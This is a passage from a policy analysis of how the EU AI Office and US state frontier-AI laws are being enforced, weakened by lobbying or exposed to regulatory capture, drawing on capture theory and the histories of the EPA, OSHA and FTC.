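The official reasons for the delay were missing standards and the late appointment of national authorities. The first is at least partly true. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* reported that several of the European standards had gone out for public comment in the spring of 2026 and that others were in the final approval process. Without the delay, companies would have had to meet the high-risk rules in August, before the full set of standards was finished. GPAI providers, by contrast, had had the Code of Practice since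 July 2025. Before the company heads wrote their letter, the Commission had also named missing tools as a reason for a pause.

But missing standards can't explain why legislators weakened the duty on AI literacy or took machinery out of the Act's direct scope. The official reasons for those changes were the burden on small companies and the overlap between two laws.

**The number of companies affected.** The high-risk rules apply to many kinds of business in every member state, including banks and manufacturers, so most governments could name a large employer that would bear the cost. The GPAI rules apply to a few dozen companies, and the strictest ones to a handful, most of them American. The machinery exemption fits this explanation better than the one about standards, because machine builders got it even though the delay had already given them more time.

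Worries about competitiveness best explain why the Commission reopened the Act. In November 2024, EU leaders called for "a simplification revolution". Since February 2025 the Commission has proposed ten packages of amendments, on subjects including farming, chemicals, defence and cars, according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Most of the laws they would amend have nothing to do with AI or American technology companies, so the AI Act would probably have ended up in a package however gently the AI Office behaved. But competitiveness alone doesn't explain why the GPAI rules survived, since Mistral, Europe's best-known model developer, had signed the letter asking for relief.

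Most likely, the drive for competitiveness opened the Act to changes, while missing standards and the number of companies affected determined which parts to delay. The effects of these two factors are hard to separate because the rules that lacked standards were also the ones that applied to most companies.

Lobbyists had unusually good access to the drafting. Of the 138 participants in five Commission workshops that fed into the Omnibus, 114 represented companies and nine represented civil-society groups, according to the campaign group LobbyControl. LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory, another campaign group, found that the proposal closely matched what large technology companies had asked for. This match is weak evidence of influence, because some governments wanted the same things for their own reasons. Meta, the biggest lobbying spender, also complained to the Irish government,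 which took over the Council presidency in July 2026, that the Omnibus "falls significantly short" and asked for a pause on other digital laws.

### Three state laws with small fines

California passed the first American law on frontier AI, SB 53, in September 2025. New York followed with the RAISE Act in December and Illinois with SB 315 in July 2026. All three require the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents.

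| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Normal deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |

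Illinois shortens the deadline to 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to the Illinois Senate Democrats. The state's attorney general enforces the law, and private citizens can't sue under it.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, ten times the final amounts. According to the law firm Fisher Phillips, industry groups called the bill premature and a threat to innovation, and urged Governor Kathy Hochul to veto it. More than 100 researchers signed a letter in favour of state-level action.

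Hochul didn't veto the bill, but she proposed replacing almost all of it with the text of California's law, which legislators there had already changed to satisfy AI developers (City & State, 2025). New York's legislators negotiated some stronger provisions back in (Route Fifty, *Hochul signs watered down AI regs*, 2025). The state will also have a new oversight office with the power to write rules (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). The amendments Hochul signed in March 2026 cut both penalties by 90%. They also limited the heaviest duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, as in California (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*).

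Illinois then adopted New York's lower penalties, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes. Legislators copied from one another, so a concession that developers won in California also shaped bills in New York and Illinois.

The fines are tiny relative to the companies' revenue. A first violation carries a fine of at most $1 million, which is 0.2% of revenue for a developer that has just crossed the $500 million threshold. The company in the earlier worked example, with sales of €50 billion a year, takes in that much in about ten minutes. Its maximum fine under the AI Act would be roughly 1,500 times as large.

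The industry also put money into elections before any of these laws took effect. In August 2025 investors including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a new network of political committees called Leading the Future with more than $100 million. That November, before Hochul had signed the RAISE Act, the network named its first target, Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who had sponsored the bill and was running for Congress.

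### Federal attempts to override the states

In May 2025, before any of the three laws existed, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have blocked most state AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause. Later that year, Republican leaders tried and failed to attach a similar clause to the annual defence bill.

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that directs the Justice Department to sue states over AI laws the administration sees as hindering innovation, and threatens to withhold federal broadband funding from those states. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration has to win in court or get Congress to pass a law. Hochul signed the RAISE Act soon after the order, and IAPP called it the first major state AI law to pass despite the order.

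The small fines did not protect these laws from federal attempts to override them. Neither the attempts in Congress nor the executive order exempted states with low penalties, and the administration objected to states regulating AI at all. California's law had not yet taken effect when Trump signed the order.

Lower penalties may have helped in other ways. Hochul signed New York's bill partly in return for them, and without her signature the state might have no law. Lower penalties may also have made it easier for companies to support later bills. OpenAI endorsed Illinois's SB 315 as "one of the strongest frontier AI safety laws", according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The bill passed with support from both parties, although industry trade groups opposed it, as da Costa reports in *America’s Toughest AI Safety Law Just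 Passed in Illinois*. Having three similar laws also weakens the usual argument for federal override, which is that companies face an unworkable patchwork of state rules.

Illinois kept its fines low but added the annual audits that California and New York lack. OpenAI's support for the bill suggests that a large developer can accept demanding duties if they resemble those it already has elsewhere and the fines for breaking them are low. But low fines also limit what the audits can achieve. If an auditor finds serious failings, the state can impose only a fine of $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation, though the findings may also embarrass the developer.

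All three laws were still on the books in early December 2026. Crowell & Moring thinks they have in effect become a national standard, because federal legislation looks unlikely soon. Public concern about AI in the November elections makes it riskier for Congress to override the laws. No one can say how much the small fines helped the laws survive, because no state has enacted a frontier AI law with large fines. New York's original bill would have been the closest comparison.

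### What set off the opposition

In both cases, organised opposition came long before enforcement. European company heads asked for a pause a month before the first GPAI duties applied and more than a year before anyone could enforce them. New York's industry groups wanted a bill vetoed before it had an enforcer. The campaigns grew strongest as a signature or a start date approached. That makes sense because every company covered by a new duty pays to comply from the first day, while only those caught breaking the rules pay fines.

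Companies may still have been lobbying against fines they expected, and a regulator known for large fines may provoke more lobbying against the next law it would enforce. The campaigns over the Omnibus and the state laws can't be used to measure this, because both took place before there were any fines.

The GDPR offers some evidence that fines give campaigners better arguments. In April 2025 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that LobbyControl describes as funded by big technology companies, published a blog post calling GDPR fines on American companies unfair. The post urged the Trump administration to fight back against EU laws. The Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR seven months later, but they probably would not have satisfied the think tank because they left the fines unchanged.

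A gentle start can't prevent opposition that already exists, but the AI Office can avoid adding new opponents. For that, the number of companies affected seems to matter more than the size of any one fine. A large fine on OpenAI would cost Airbus or BNP Paribas nothing, so it would give them no new reason to campaign against the Act, but stricter paperwork for every company that uses AI would. The main exception would be American tariffs in response to the fine, since they could hurt European exporters in any industry.

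## Capture of the regulator

Companies can also weaken a law without changing its text, by influencing the officials who apply it. Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it supervises instead of the public. A captured regulator may keep its powers, budget and staff but stop using them against the most important companies.

An industry may even want such a law to last. In 1892 the American lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, which supervised the railroads. Olney wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision, although that supervision was "almost entirely nominal", and that it would side more with the railroads as it aged. Scholars often cite the letter as proof of capture, but Carpenter and Moss (2014) point out in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*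 that it only shows what one interested observer expected.

### Theories of capture

The economist George Stigler made the idea of regulatory capture famous with *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), although Carrigan and Coglianese note in a chapter on the article that it never uses the phrase. The article argues that industries usually acquire regulation and that it works mainly for their benefit. Companies often prefer rules to subsidies because rules can keep out newcomers, who would share in any subsidy. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed a single new major airline since 1938.

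Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking freight from the railroads. Limits were looser where farmers owned many trucks and where rail journeys were long, because trucks competed less with trains over long distances. They were also looser where roads were better, which is what one would expect if states only wanted to protect their roads. The three factors explained about half of the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. The pattern fits the theory but doesn't show that railroads caused it. Stronger evidence comes from Texas and Louisiana, which halved the permitted load for trucks that served two or more railroad stations and so competed with trains.

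In *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1988; journal version 1991), Laffont and Tirole model a legislature that employs an agency because a company knows more about itself than legislators do. If the agency discovers something that would lead to tougher treatment, the company gains from the agency's silence and can reward it, for example with jobs later. An industry that benefits from legislators' ignorance therefore has more power than a group that benefits when they are informed. The legislature's best defence is to reduce what the company can gain from the agency's silence.

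This reasoning is a problem for supporters of large fines, because a larger fine makes an official's silence more valuable to the company. In the earlier worked example, the company's expected fine was €143 million. Giving an official a job at €1 million a year for five years would cost it less than 4% of that. But smaller fines also deter less.

Carpenter and Moss think scholars diagnose capture too easily, often by noticing that a rule benefits an industry and assuming the industry arranged it. They define capture as regulation that the industry, through its own intent and action, repeatedly turns away from the public interest and towards its own. To establish it, a critic should:

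- say what the public interest requires, in terms that somebody could show to be wrong;
- show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest;
- show that the industry acted deliberately, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move.

The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* calls this an exceptionally demanding definition. Even the Civil Aeronautics Board, which Carpenter and Moss consider the closest case, probably doesn't meet it without controversy. They accept that the standard will miss some real capture, because they believe false accusations are more common. Carpenter later suggested in ProMarket that critics could measure the public interest by what a statute was meant to achieve. That would give critics of the AI Office a benchmark, though a loose one where the Act uses words such as "adequate".

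Capture is also a matter of degree. If a rule's benefits exceed its costs by €40 million a year, capture that wastes €10 million is "weak" in Carpenter and Moss's terms, and capture that wastes €50 million is "strong". Only strong capture justifies scrapping the rule or starting again. In the same book's conclusion, they suspect strong capture is rare. They also think companies now more often try to weaken rules than to use them against rivals, and weakening is the kind of capture that matters most for the AI Act.

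### Explanations that look like capture

A regulator that rarely acts against large companies may lack staff, honestly agree with them, or expect to lose in court. Evidence can sometimes distinguish between these explanations.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of staff | Every kind of case is slow | Cases against outsiders move quickly and cases against regular partners don't |
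| Honest agreement | Independent experts reach the same view | Other regulators keep reaching the opposite view |
| Fear of losing in court | The regulator acts where the law is clear | It drops cases similar to ones it has won |
| Capture | Policy changes follow private requests and have no other good explanation | The regulator is tough on what the companies care about most |

American radio regulation shows that honest agreement between a regulator and industry can be mistaken for capture. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to expand the broadcasting band, and historians commonly blamed established stations that wanted to keep out competitors. According to Moss and Carpenter, a closer study found no evidence of improper influence. Listeners and radio manufacturers had also supported the decision because it kept costs down and protected reception. Reiss (2014) goes further and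 argues that calling a close relationship between regulators and companies "capture" hides its benefits, since regulators need companies' knowledge.

Capture and caution overlap. Carpenter and Moss count a regulator whom companies scare off with legal or political threats as a possible case of capture. If the AI Office dropped a case because its lawyers thought the Act didn't cover model testing, that would be caution. If a company's threat of years of litigation made the office drop a case it expected to win, the company would have deliberately changed policy. Either way, outsiders would see only that the AI Office had made no decision.

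### How dialogue can turn into capture

Ayres and Braithwaite (1991), in *Tripartism*, concede that the conditions that encourage cooperation also encourage capture. Officials and companies learn to trust each other when they meet repeatedly and have room to make deals. The usual remedies for capture are to rotate staff, limit officials' discretion and have one agency supervise many industries, but these also make cooperation harder. The AI Office's work on frontier models has the features that worry Ayres and Braithwaite, since a small team deals continually with a few companies in one industry.

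Capture could begin without anyone behaving badly. In regular private meetings, the engineers who would have to run a test tell officials why it is impractical, and the officials seldom hear from anyone who disagrees. Over time, the officials may adopt the companies' view of which demands are realistic. Carpenter and Moss call this cultural capture, but only when the companies intend it.

Relying on the company's own evaluations makes it harder for officials to correct that impression, because the company chooses which tests to run and how to describe the results. If the Office can't repeat the tests, it can check whether the paperwork is complete but not whether the conclusions are right. Uuk reports that the November open letter to EU leaders complained that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. Relying on the company also discourages officials from escalating,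 because a company under investigation may stop volunteering anything it isn't legally obliged to hand over.

Staff movement between the regulator and providers can strengthen the habit. An official who hopes to work for a provider has a reason not to offend it, and one who used to work there may find its assumptions natural. Staff movement doesn't always make officials more lenient, since they can also impress future employers by running a difficult case well. People who have worked in an AI lab also know where to look for problems.

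The last step is a series of unpublished concessions. The Office might allow extra time for a report, or accept a narrower test than the Code of Practice suggests. Each concession may be sensible, but critics cannot object to decisions they never see. After several years, the company can tell a tougher official that the Office has always accepted its practice. That would be a good defence against a fine, because the Commission has to prove intent or negligence.

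Ayres and Braithwaite show mathematically how little capture it takes to disable the enforcement pyramid. This illustration uses the company's payoffs from the earlier version of Scholz's game and gives the regulator matching ones. The regulator gets 3 if both sides cooperate, 5 if it is harsh with a cooperative company, 1 if both fight, and 0 if it is lenient with a company that cheats. It puts weight *a* on the company's interests and 1 − *a* on its own.

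- Punishing a cheat raises the regulator's own payoff from 0 to 1 and cuts the company's from 5 to 1. The regulator's net gain is (1 − *a*) × 1 − *a* × 4 = 1 − 5*a*, which reaches zero when *a* is 0.2.
- Being harsh with a cooperative company raises the regulator's own payoff from 3 to 5 and cuts the company's from 3 to 0. The net gain is (1 − *a*) × 2 − *a* × 3 = 2 − 5*a*, which reaches zero when *a* is 0.4.

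Ayres and Braithwaite consider some capture desirable because a regulator that cares a little about companies is less tempted to harass those that cooperate. With the payoffs used here, however, the regulator stops punishing companies that cheat at half the level of sympathy needed to stop it harassing cooperative ones. Different payoffs would change both thresholds.

### How early fines can go wrong

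A regulator can impose large early fines without being independent. Under pressure to act quickly, it may choose a company with few allies and no history of dialogue with it, and fine that company heavily while leaving alone the companies it regularly works with. Those companies would benefit both from escaping scrutiny and from the fine on their rival. This would come close to Stigler's point that industries use regulation to keep out competitors.

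In frontier AI, the likely targets of a captured regulator would be providers outside the Code of Practice, particularly small developers or Chinese companies. Some extra scrutiny of them is justified because the AI Office knows less about what they do. But a provider that has already paid to follow the Code may also want the Office to be strict with competitors that haven't. The economist Kip Viscusi saw similar behavior in the American textile industry, where large firms stopped asking for changes to a cotton-dust standard once they had met it. He concluded that they valued it as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that inertia or public support for the standard could also explain its stability.

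Comparing how a regulator treats similar breaches by partners and outsiders would reveal more about capture than adding up its fines. So far, the only companies the AI Office is known to have questioned individually are OpenAI and Anthropic, two of its closest partners under the Code, which is evidence against favouritism. The test will be whether it sends Google and Meta equivalent questions about the incidents reported at their companies.

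### The accusations against Ireland's regulator

Critics of Ireland's data protection authority point to its slow cases, its many amicable settlements and its contacts with companies. The privacy group noyb alleged in 2021 that Facebook had worked out its contract-based justification for advertising in ten confidential meetings with the authority before the GDPR took effect. The authority rejected the accusation. In a later draft decision, it accepted that Facebook could in principle rely on a contract, but the European Data Protection Board overturned that view. The authority also asked noyb to sign a confidentiality agreement as a condition of staying in the case. noyb refused and filed a corruption complaint with Austrian prosecutors.

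In May 2021 the European Parliament called on the Commission to open legal proceedings against Ireland for failing to enforce the GDPR. Two months later, an Irish parliamentary committee urged Ireland's data protection authority to shift its emphasis from guidance to enforcement.

The strongest evidence of leniency is that the Board repeatedly overruled the Irish authority. In December 2022 the Board told the authority to open a new investigation of Facebook and Instagram, and the authority sued, arguing that the Board had no power to order one. The EU's General Court rejected that argument in January 2025. Suing to avoid investigating Meta looks bad, but an authority that had not been captured might also have sued to defend its right to choose its own cases.

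The most disputed appointment came in September 2025, when the Irish government made Niamh Sweeney, a former senior lobbyist for Facebook and WhatsApp, the authority's third commissioner. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties complained to the European Commission, which replied that member states are responsible for such appointments. The government defended the appointment by saying she had won an open competition. Her appointment can't explain the decisions that the Board overruled years earlier. Her colleagues' pending decision on Meta, which the High Court allowed to go ahead in May, will be a better guide to whether anything has changed.

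The authority's general defence is that complex cases take time and that Irish courts demand careful procedure. The TikTok judgment supports this defence, since the High Court cancelled the orders partly because the authority had refused to consider an expert opinion. The authority has also announced larger fines than any other European data protection authority. But the Board had increased several of the largest, so the total overstates how severe the authority wanted to be.

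The case that Ireland's authority was captured does not fully meet Carpenter and Moss's test. The GDPR, as the Board interprets it, provides a benchmark, and the overturned drafts show that the authority repeatedly fell short of it. But the test also requires proof that the companies' efforts caused the leniency, and that proof is missing. Ireland depends heavily on American technology companies for tax revenue and jobs, so officials may have been cautious without anyone asking them to be.

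The European Data Protection Board partly made up for this weakness because it could overrule the lead authority. No outside body can order the AI Office to open a case or raise a fine, so a lenient AI Office would be harder to correct than a lenient Irish data protection authority.

### The AI Office's dependence on providers

Providers influenced the rules they now follow. Nearly a thousand participants commented on drafts of the Code of Practice, but model providers also had separate workshops with the independent experts who chaired the drafting. In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained that civil-society groups had no comparable access. In March, members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act had objected to a draft that made assessing some risks, including large-scale discrimination, voluntary.

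That is evidence of privileged access and of a change that companies wanted. It doesn't show that access caused the change, and there was a good reason to consult the providers, who know most about testing their own models. The result didn't suit all of them, since Meta refused to sign. Access has continued. According to GPAI Oversight, a website that follows the rules, a taskforce of signatories chaired by the AI Office first met in January 2026. Its work includes giving input on the Office's guidance.

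Few people can check the companies' claims. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the unit that evaluates frontier models at 36 people in July, close to the Commission's own figure. Virkkunen said most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

Even if the EU's 2027 budget funds the extra posts that the Commission has proposed, the AI Office will have far fewer than the 160 general-purpose AI supervisors that Pour Demain recommended for 2030. AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026) predicts that, with so few staff, the Office will act mostly on complaints. If so, companies whose failings outsiders can't see would be the least likely to face enforcement.

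Low pay makes it harder for the EU AI Office to recruit. In autumn 2025, Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the Office advertised lightly taxed salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, while technical staff at leading AI companies can easily earn more than $1 million a year. Applicants took other jobs while they waited months for an answer. The Office also hires only EU citizens, whereas the UK's AI Security Institute accepts most nationalities for many technical roles. By August 2025 the institute had about 250 staff, roughly 90 of them technical.

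The known staff moves don't show a revolving door between the Office and the companies. Transformer named one recruit from Google and one from the UK institute, and found that at least two people had left the Office for the institute. For now, low pay seems to limit the Office's capacity more than it creates conflicts of interest, though it makes it easy for companies to hire away the few officials who understand their models.

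The Office also has two jobs. The European Commission says the Office enforces the GPAI rules and promotes an "innovative ecosystem of trustworthy AI", with separate units for each. The Minerals Management Service, which regulated American offshore oil drilling, also had potentially incompatible aims. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, many people called it captured. Moss and Carpenter describe research that traced some of its pro-industry behaviour to voters and legislators, who had given it those aims. The government still dismantled the agency, which suggests that a regulator can be dismantled after a disaster whether or not the accusation of capture is accurate.

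### Safeguards

Publication is the easiest protection against hidden concessions. The Commission usually publishes its final decisions in competition cases, but a dialogue that ends without a decision may leave nothing to publish. The Office could list the companies it has questioned and briefly explain why it closed each matter. Companies would object that this damages their reputation before anyone has found a breach, and some security details would have to stay secret. Publishing summaries after a case closes would largely avoid both problems.

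The Scientific Panel's alerts can make it harder for the Office to ignore a risk, but they can't force it to open a case. The panel draws on a small profession in which many people have worked with the companies or hope to. Moss and Carpenter discuss this as indirect capture, in which an industry influences the experts a regulator relies on. Their book suggests appointing people inside agencies to argue the opposing view, and recruiting from a wider range of backgrounds.

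Outside evaluators could let the AI Office check a company's results without building a large laboratory of its own, but Christoph warns that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models. Some economists recommend splitting supervision between bodies so that a company has to win over more than one. Moss and Carpenter doubt that this works in highly complex industries, because it can leave each body with less expertise. The Office would probably benefit more from a second opinion from the UK institute on the most important models than from dividing its own staff.

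The complaint and whistleblower channels that the Office opened in August could expose hidden concessions and failings. Companies that build on another provider's model may spot faults early, but they may hesitate to report a supplier they depend on. Whistleblowers are the best defence against selective evaluations because they can know which results a company left out. But the information goes to the Office, which might itself be captured and isn't obliged to act on a complaint.

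Ayres and Braithwaite propose countering capture by bringing in a third party, which they call tripartism. A public-interest group would see everything the regulator sees, take part when the regulator and the company negotiate a deal, and have the same right as the regulator to take the company to court. It would not need to attend every meeting. Their example is an Australian consumer federation that could join only about 50 committees on product standards at a time. It asked others to send it drafts and minutes, and the standards body kept it informed because it expected the federation to find out anyway.

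Ayres and Braithwaite describe their case for giving interest groups regulatory powers as purely theoretical. *Self‐interest and responsive regulation* objects that they underestimate the many ways such groups exert influence, so these powers may not serve the general welfare. A group could also trade its silence for concessions on its own favourite issue. Ayres and Braithwaite partly address this risk by letting rival groups compete for the role.

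The EU has adopted a weak version of this. Uuk reports that the AI Act's Advisory Forum elected two co-chairs in November 2026, one of them from a civil-society organisation. The Forum gives advice but has no seat in the AI Office's dialogues with individual providers. The GDPR goes further by letting groups such as noyb file complaints on behalf of users and challenge an authority that does nothing. The Irish cases against Meta began this way.

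Full access to case files would be hard to justify for frontier models, because the files may describe how to defeat a model's safeguards or attack a company's systems. A more realistic arrangement would let a few security-cleared representatives see proposed commitments before the Commission makes them binding. They could then publish an objection without revealing technical details, and the Commission would have to explain why it disagreed.

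## How legislatures treated earlier agencies that enforced hard

Legislatures can take powers away from a regulator even when companies have failed to capture it. Kovacic and Winerman (2015), in *The Federal Trade Commission as an Independent Agency*, argue that political pressure grows with the sanctions an agency can impose and with how aggressively it does its job, while politicians mostly ignore weak agencies. If they are right, a regulator that issues fines early takes a political risk.

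Three American agencies from the 1970s allow a rough test, because it is now clear which of their powers lasted. Congress strengthened the laws that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) enforced, but it exempted many small firms from inspections by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and briefly let the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) run out of money.

### The EPA and large polluters

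William Ruckelshaus, the EPA's first administrator, told the EPA Alumni Association (2013) that public concern about pollution was at a peak when the agency opened in December 1970. Ruckelshaus had taken polluters to court as a state lawyer in Indiana. In EPA's *Environmental Regulation*, he recalls that the new agency's most important task was to establish its credibility, and that enforcement was one way to do it.

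A week after taking office, William Ruckelshaus, the EPA's first administrator, told a meeting of big-city mayors that the agency was serving notices giving Atlanta, Detroit and Cleveland 180 days to stop violating water quality standards, according to *The Guardian*, an official history of the EPA (Williams 1993). Cleveland's mayor accused him of attacking cities run by Democrats. In its first year the EPA also referred 152 cases, most of them about water pollution, to the Justice Department for prosecution.

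The notices were warnings with a deadline, and Ruckelshaus preferred to go to court only as a last resort. His approach was therefore closer to the middle of the enforcement pyramid than to a strategy of early fines. It looked tough because he chose prominent targets and announced the warnings publicly, whereas the AI Office did not name the companies it wrote to in August 2026.

He also chose to start with water pollution, because states had held powers over it for decades and citizens' groups were eager to help the agency identify big industrial polluters. He left air pollution for later, partly because much of it came from ordinary people's cars.

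The main test came from the steel company Armco. In September 1971 a federal court found that its Houston plant was dumping more than half a ton of toxic chemicals, mostly cyanides and phenols, into a shipping channel every day, and ordered it to stop. Armco's president complained to President Nixon, and the company said 300 workers would lose their jobs. A White House aide pressed the EPA to propose a 60-day stay of the order. While another aide listened, the EPA's head of enforcement telephoned his regional staff, who said Armco had planned the layoffs before the agency acted. The dispute ended after the *Washington Star* reported that Armco had given significant sums to Nixon's campaign. Armco agreed to install proven treatment technology.

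Congress took the EPA's side. A House subcommittee summoned the White House aide and EPA officials to explain themselves, and its chairman suggested that the EPA should enforce the law whatever the administration thought. In 1972 Congress passed new laws on water pollution and pesticides, according to the EPA's timeline, and overrode Nixon's veto of the water law. The EPA's enforcement probably did little to bring about these laws, because Congress had already passed the tough Clean Air Act in December 1970, when the agency was weeks old.

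The EPA fared much worse when it turned to drivers. To meet the Clean Air Act's targets in Los Angeles, it proposed a surcharge on more than 90,000 downtown parking spaces that would have reached $450 per space by 1976, or over $40 million a year in total. Businesses and labour leaders protested together, and a California Democrat proposed an amendment to suspend the EPA's transport rules. The agency backed down on parking, but its rules for car makers and factories survived. By 1974 its officials estimated that industry was emitting 25% less sulphur dioxide than in 1970. Williams concludes that people supported clean air until they had to pay for it themselves.

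### OSHA and small employers

OSHA opened in 1971 with authority over almost every US private employer. It began with many "consensus standards", which industry and professional bodies had written as voluntary guidance and which now had the force of law. Levin writes in *Politics and Polarity* that critics accused the agency of zealously policing requirements that had nothing to do with real dangers, and of penalising employers with excellent safety records.

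OSHA did make concessions. It started to correct the consensus standards, eased its record-keeping rules in January 1972, and granted its first temporary exemption from a standard, to Boeing, according to the Department of Labor's *George Guenther Administration, 1971-1973*. But to get such an exemption, an employer had to convince OSHA that it offered equivalent protection, which is much easier for an aircraft manufacturer than for a small workshop. In the spring of 1972, small businesses, led by a group in Wyoming, began a campaign to cut back enforcement.

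Congress reacted within months to enforcement by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). In June 1972 the Senate voted to limit the workplace safety law for a year to businesses with 15 or more employees, although its Appropriations Committee had proposed money for 400 more inspectors. Between 1971 and 1976 members of Congress introduced about a hundred bills a year to restrict OSHA. After 1976 exemptions for small firms became a regular part of the annual spending laws.

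Congress still limits OSHA's spending on enforcement against small employers. OSHA's current instructions apply the limits to farms with ten or fewer staff, and to other employers of that size in industries with below-average injury rates. Congress imposed the limits without changing the text of the underlying law. The Congressional Research Service notes that the law still covers employers with a single worker, so a small firm can have a legal duty that OSHA mostly can't spend money enforcing.

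A broader 1979 bill would have exempted all employers with good safety records from inspection, whatever their size, but it was defeated in 1980, according to the trade magazine ISHN. The agency then shrank by 25% under President Reagan, from 2,951 staff in 1980 to 2,211 in 1987. It also nearly stopped making new rules on health hazards. The Center for Public Integrity (2015), an investigative news organisation, counted seven such standards in two decades, one of which Congress revoked, compared with six in 1978 alone. The Center blamed the White House and federal agencies for the slowdown, as well as industry and Congress.

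### Research on rigid enforcement

Eugene Bardach and Robert Kagan's *Going by the Book* (1982) is the best-known explanation of why agencies like OSHA caused so much resentment. They argue that legislators took away inspectors' discretion for fear of capture. Inspectors then had to cite breaches that did no harm in the particular workplace, which Bardach and Kagan call regulatory unreasonableness. They thought a good inspector should overlook trivial faults in return for an employer's work on serious ones. Strict rules for officials, a common remedy for capture, can therefore help produce the backlash that weakens a law.

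In *Cooperative Regulatory Enforcement and the Politics of Administrative Effectiveness* (1991), the political scientist Scholz, who had modelled enforcement as a repeated game in 1984, analysed OSHA enforcement state by state. He found that cooperation made enforcement more effective at reducing workplace injuries. But the people the law was meant to protect opposed cooperation and sabotaged it.

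Scholz explains workers' and unions' opposition to cooperative enforcement as a problem of control. They can count citations and fines, but they can't easily tell whether an inspector who overlooks a breach is making a good bargain or giving in to the company. If he is right, a regulator that relies on dialogue may improve safety while losing the supporters it needs when legislators attack it. Campaigners who know little about the AI Office's private dialogues with providers have the same difficulty.

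The study does not show that penalties are unnecessary. Gray and Scholz, in *A Behavioral Approach to Compliance*, estimated that 10% more OSHA inspections with penalties would reduce accidents by 2%. The two findings are compatible if cooperation works best when employers also expect penalties.

### The FTC and whole industries

The FTC's trouble came mainly from rules it proposed for entire industries. In 1975 Congress confirmed its power to make such rules, and the agency began 16 major rulemakings in 15 months and three more by the end of 1978, according to Muris's *Rules Without Reason*. Only five of the 19 ended in final rules. The proposals affected used-car dealers and funeral directors, among others. The agency was also suing the largest oil and cereal companies under antitrust law.

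The most controversial proposal, in 1978, concerned television advertising to children. It had three parts, as Beales (2004), in *Advertising to Kids and the FTC*, describes:

- a ban on all advertising to audiences with many children too young to understand what an advertisement is for, which at first meant under eight;
- a ban on advertising the foods worst for teeth to audiences with many older children;
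- a requirement that companies advertising other sugary foods to older children also pay for nutritional or health messages.

Parents' and consumer groups had asked the FTC to act, but the *Washington Post*, normally sympathetic to the agency, ridiculed it in an editorial as a "national nanny". Michael Pertschuk, then the FTC's chairman, later called the editorial politically devastating because the agency had presented itself as the defender of the family. In *Stoning the National Nanny* (1981), he recalls press reports that the affected industries had raised $16 million to fight the proposal.

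Other industries joined in, and the renewal of the agency's three-year authorisation gave them an opportunity. Riegel (1981), in *The FTC in the 1980's*, calls this authorisation the agency's Achilles' heel. Pertschuk says that over seven days of Senate hearings in 1979, no industry witness criticised a final action or a rule already in force. As with the AI Act, the companies campaigned mostly against rules that had not yet taken effect.

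Funeral directors showed how much influence small local businesses can have. The FTC wanted them to list their prices and tell the truth about what the law required. One congressman who usually supported the agency told Pertschuk he couldn't help because a funeral director had been his campaign treasurer for ten years. In 1979 the House voted about two to one to block the rule.

The Federal Trade Commission survived because its supporters organised. Unions, consumer groups and organisations of older people formed a coalition to lobby for it, newspapers attacked Congress for serving lobbyists, and President Carter threatened a veto. Congress still let the agency's funding lapse at the start of May 1980, and staff packed their case files into boxes. Carter signed the compromise on 28 May. In his *Federal Trade Commission Improvements Act of 1980 Statement on Signing H.R. 2313* (Carter, 1980),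 he called one provision unconstitutional but said he was signing because the agency's existence was at stake.

The FTC Improvements Act of 1980 let the two houses of Congress veto any FTC rule. The Supreme Court struck down vetoes of this kind in 1983, but other limits in the law lasted longer. It barred the agency from restricting children's advertising as unfair, and allowed new studies of the insurance industry only if a congressional committee asked for them. Congress did not pass another full authorisation for more than a decade.

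The FTC kept its basic powers but used some of them less. Pertschuk reported in 1981 that the agency had dropped the children's advertising proposal, had not sought permission for new insurance studies, and had hesitated to propose a rule requiring stronger cigarette warnings. The funeral rule survived and took effect in 1984. Pertschuk attributed its survival to its simplicity, older people's support, and funeral directors' isolation from the rest of business.

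### Was it the agency or the committee?

Pertschuk accepted part of the blame, admitting that he had taken nearly a year to visit an important member of the committee that set his budget and that some of the FTC's proposed rules were too broad. Beales, who ran the agency's consumer protection bureau in 2004, put more weight on the proposal itself and thought lobbying alone could not explain such a severe reaction.

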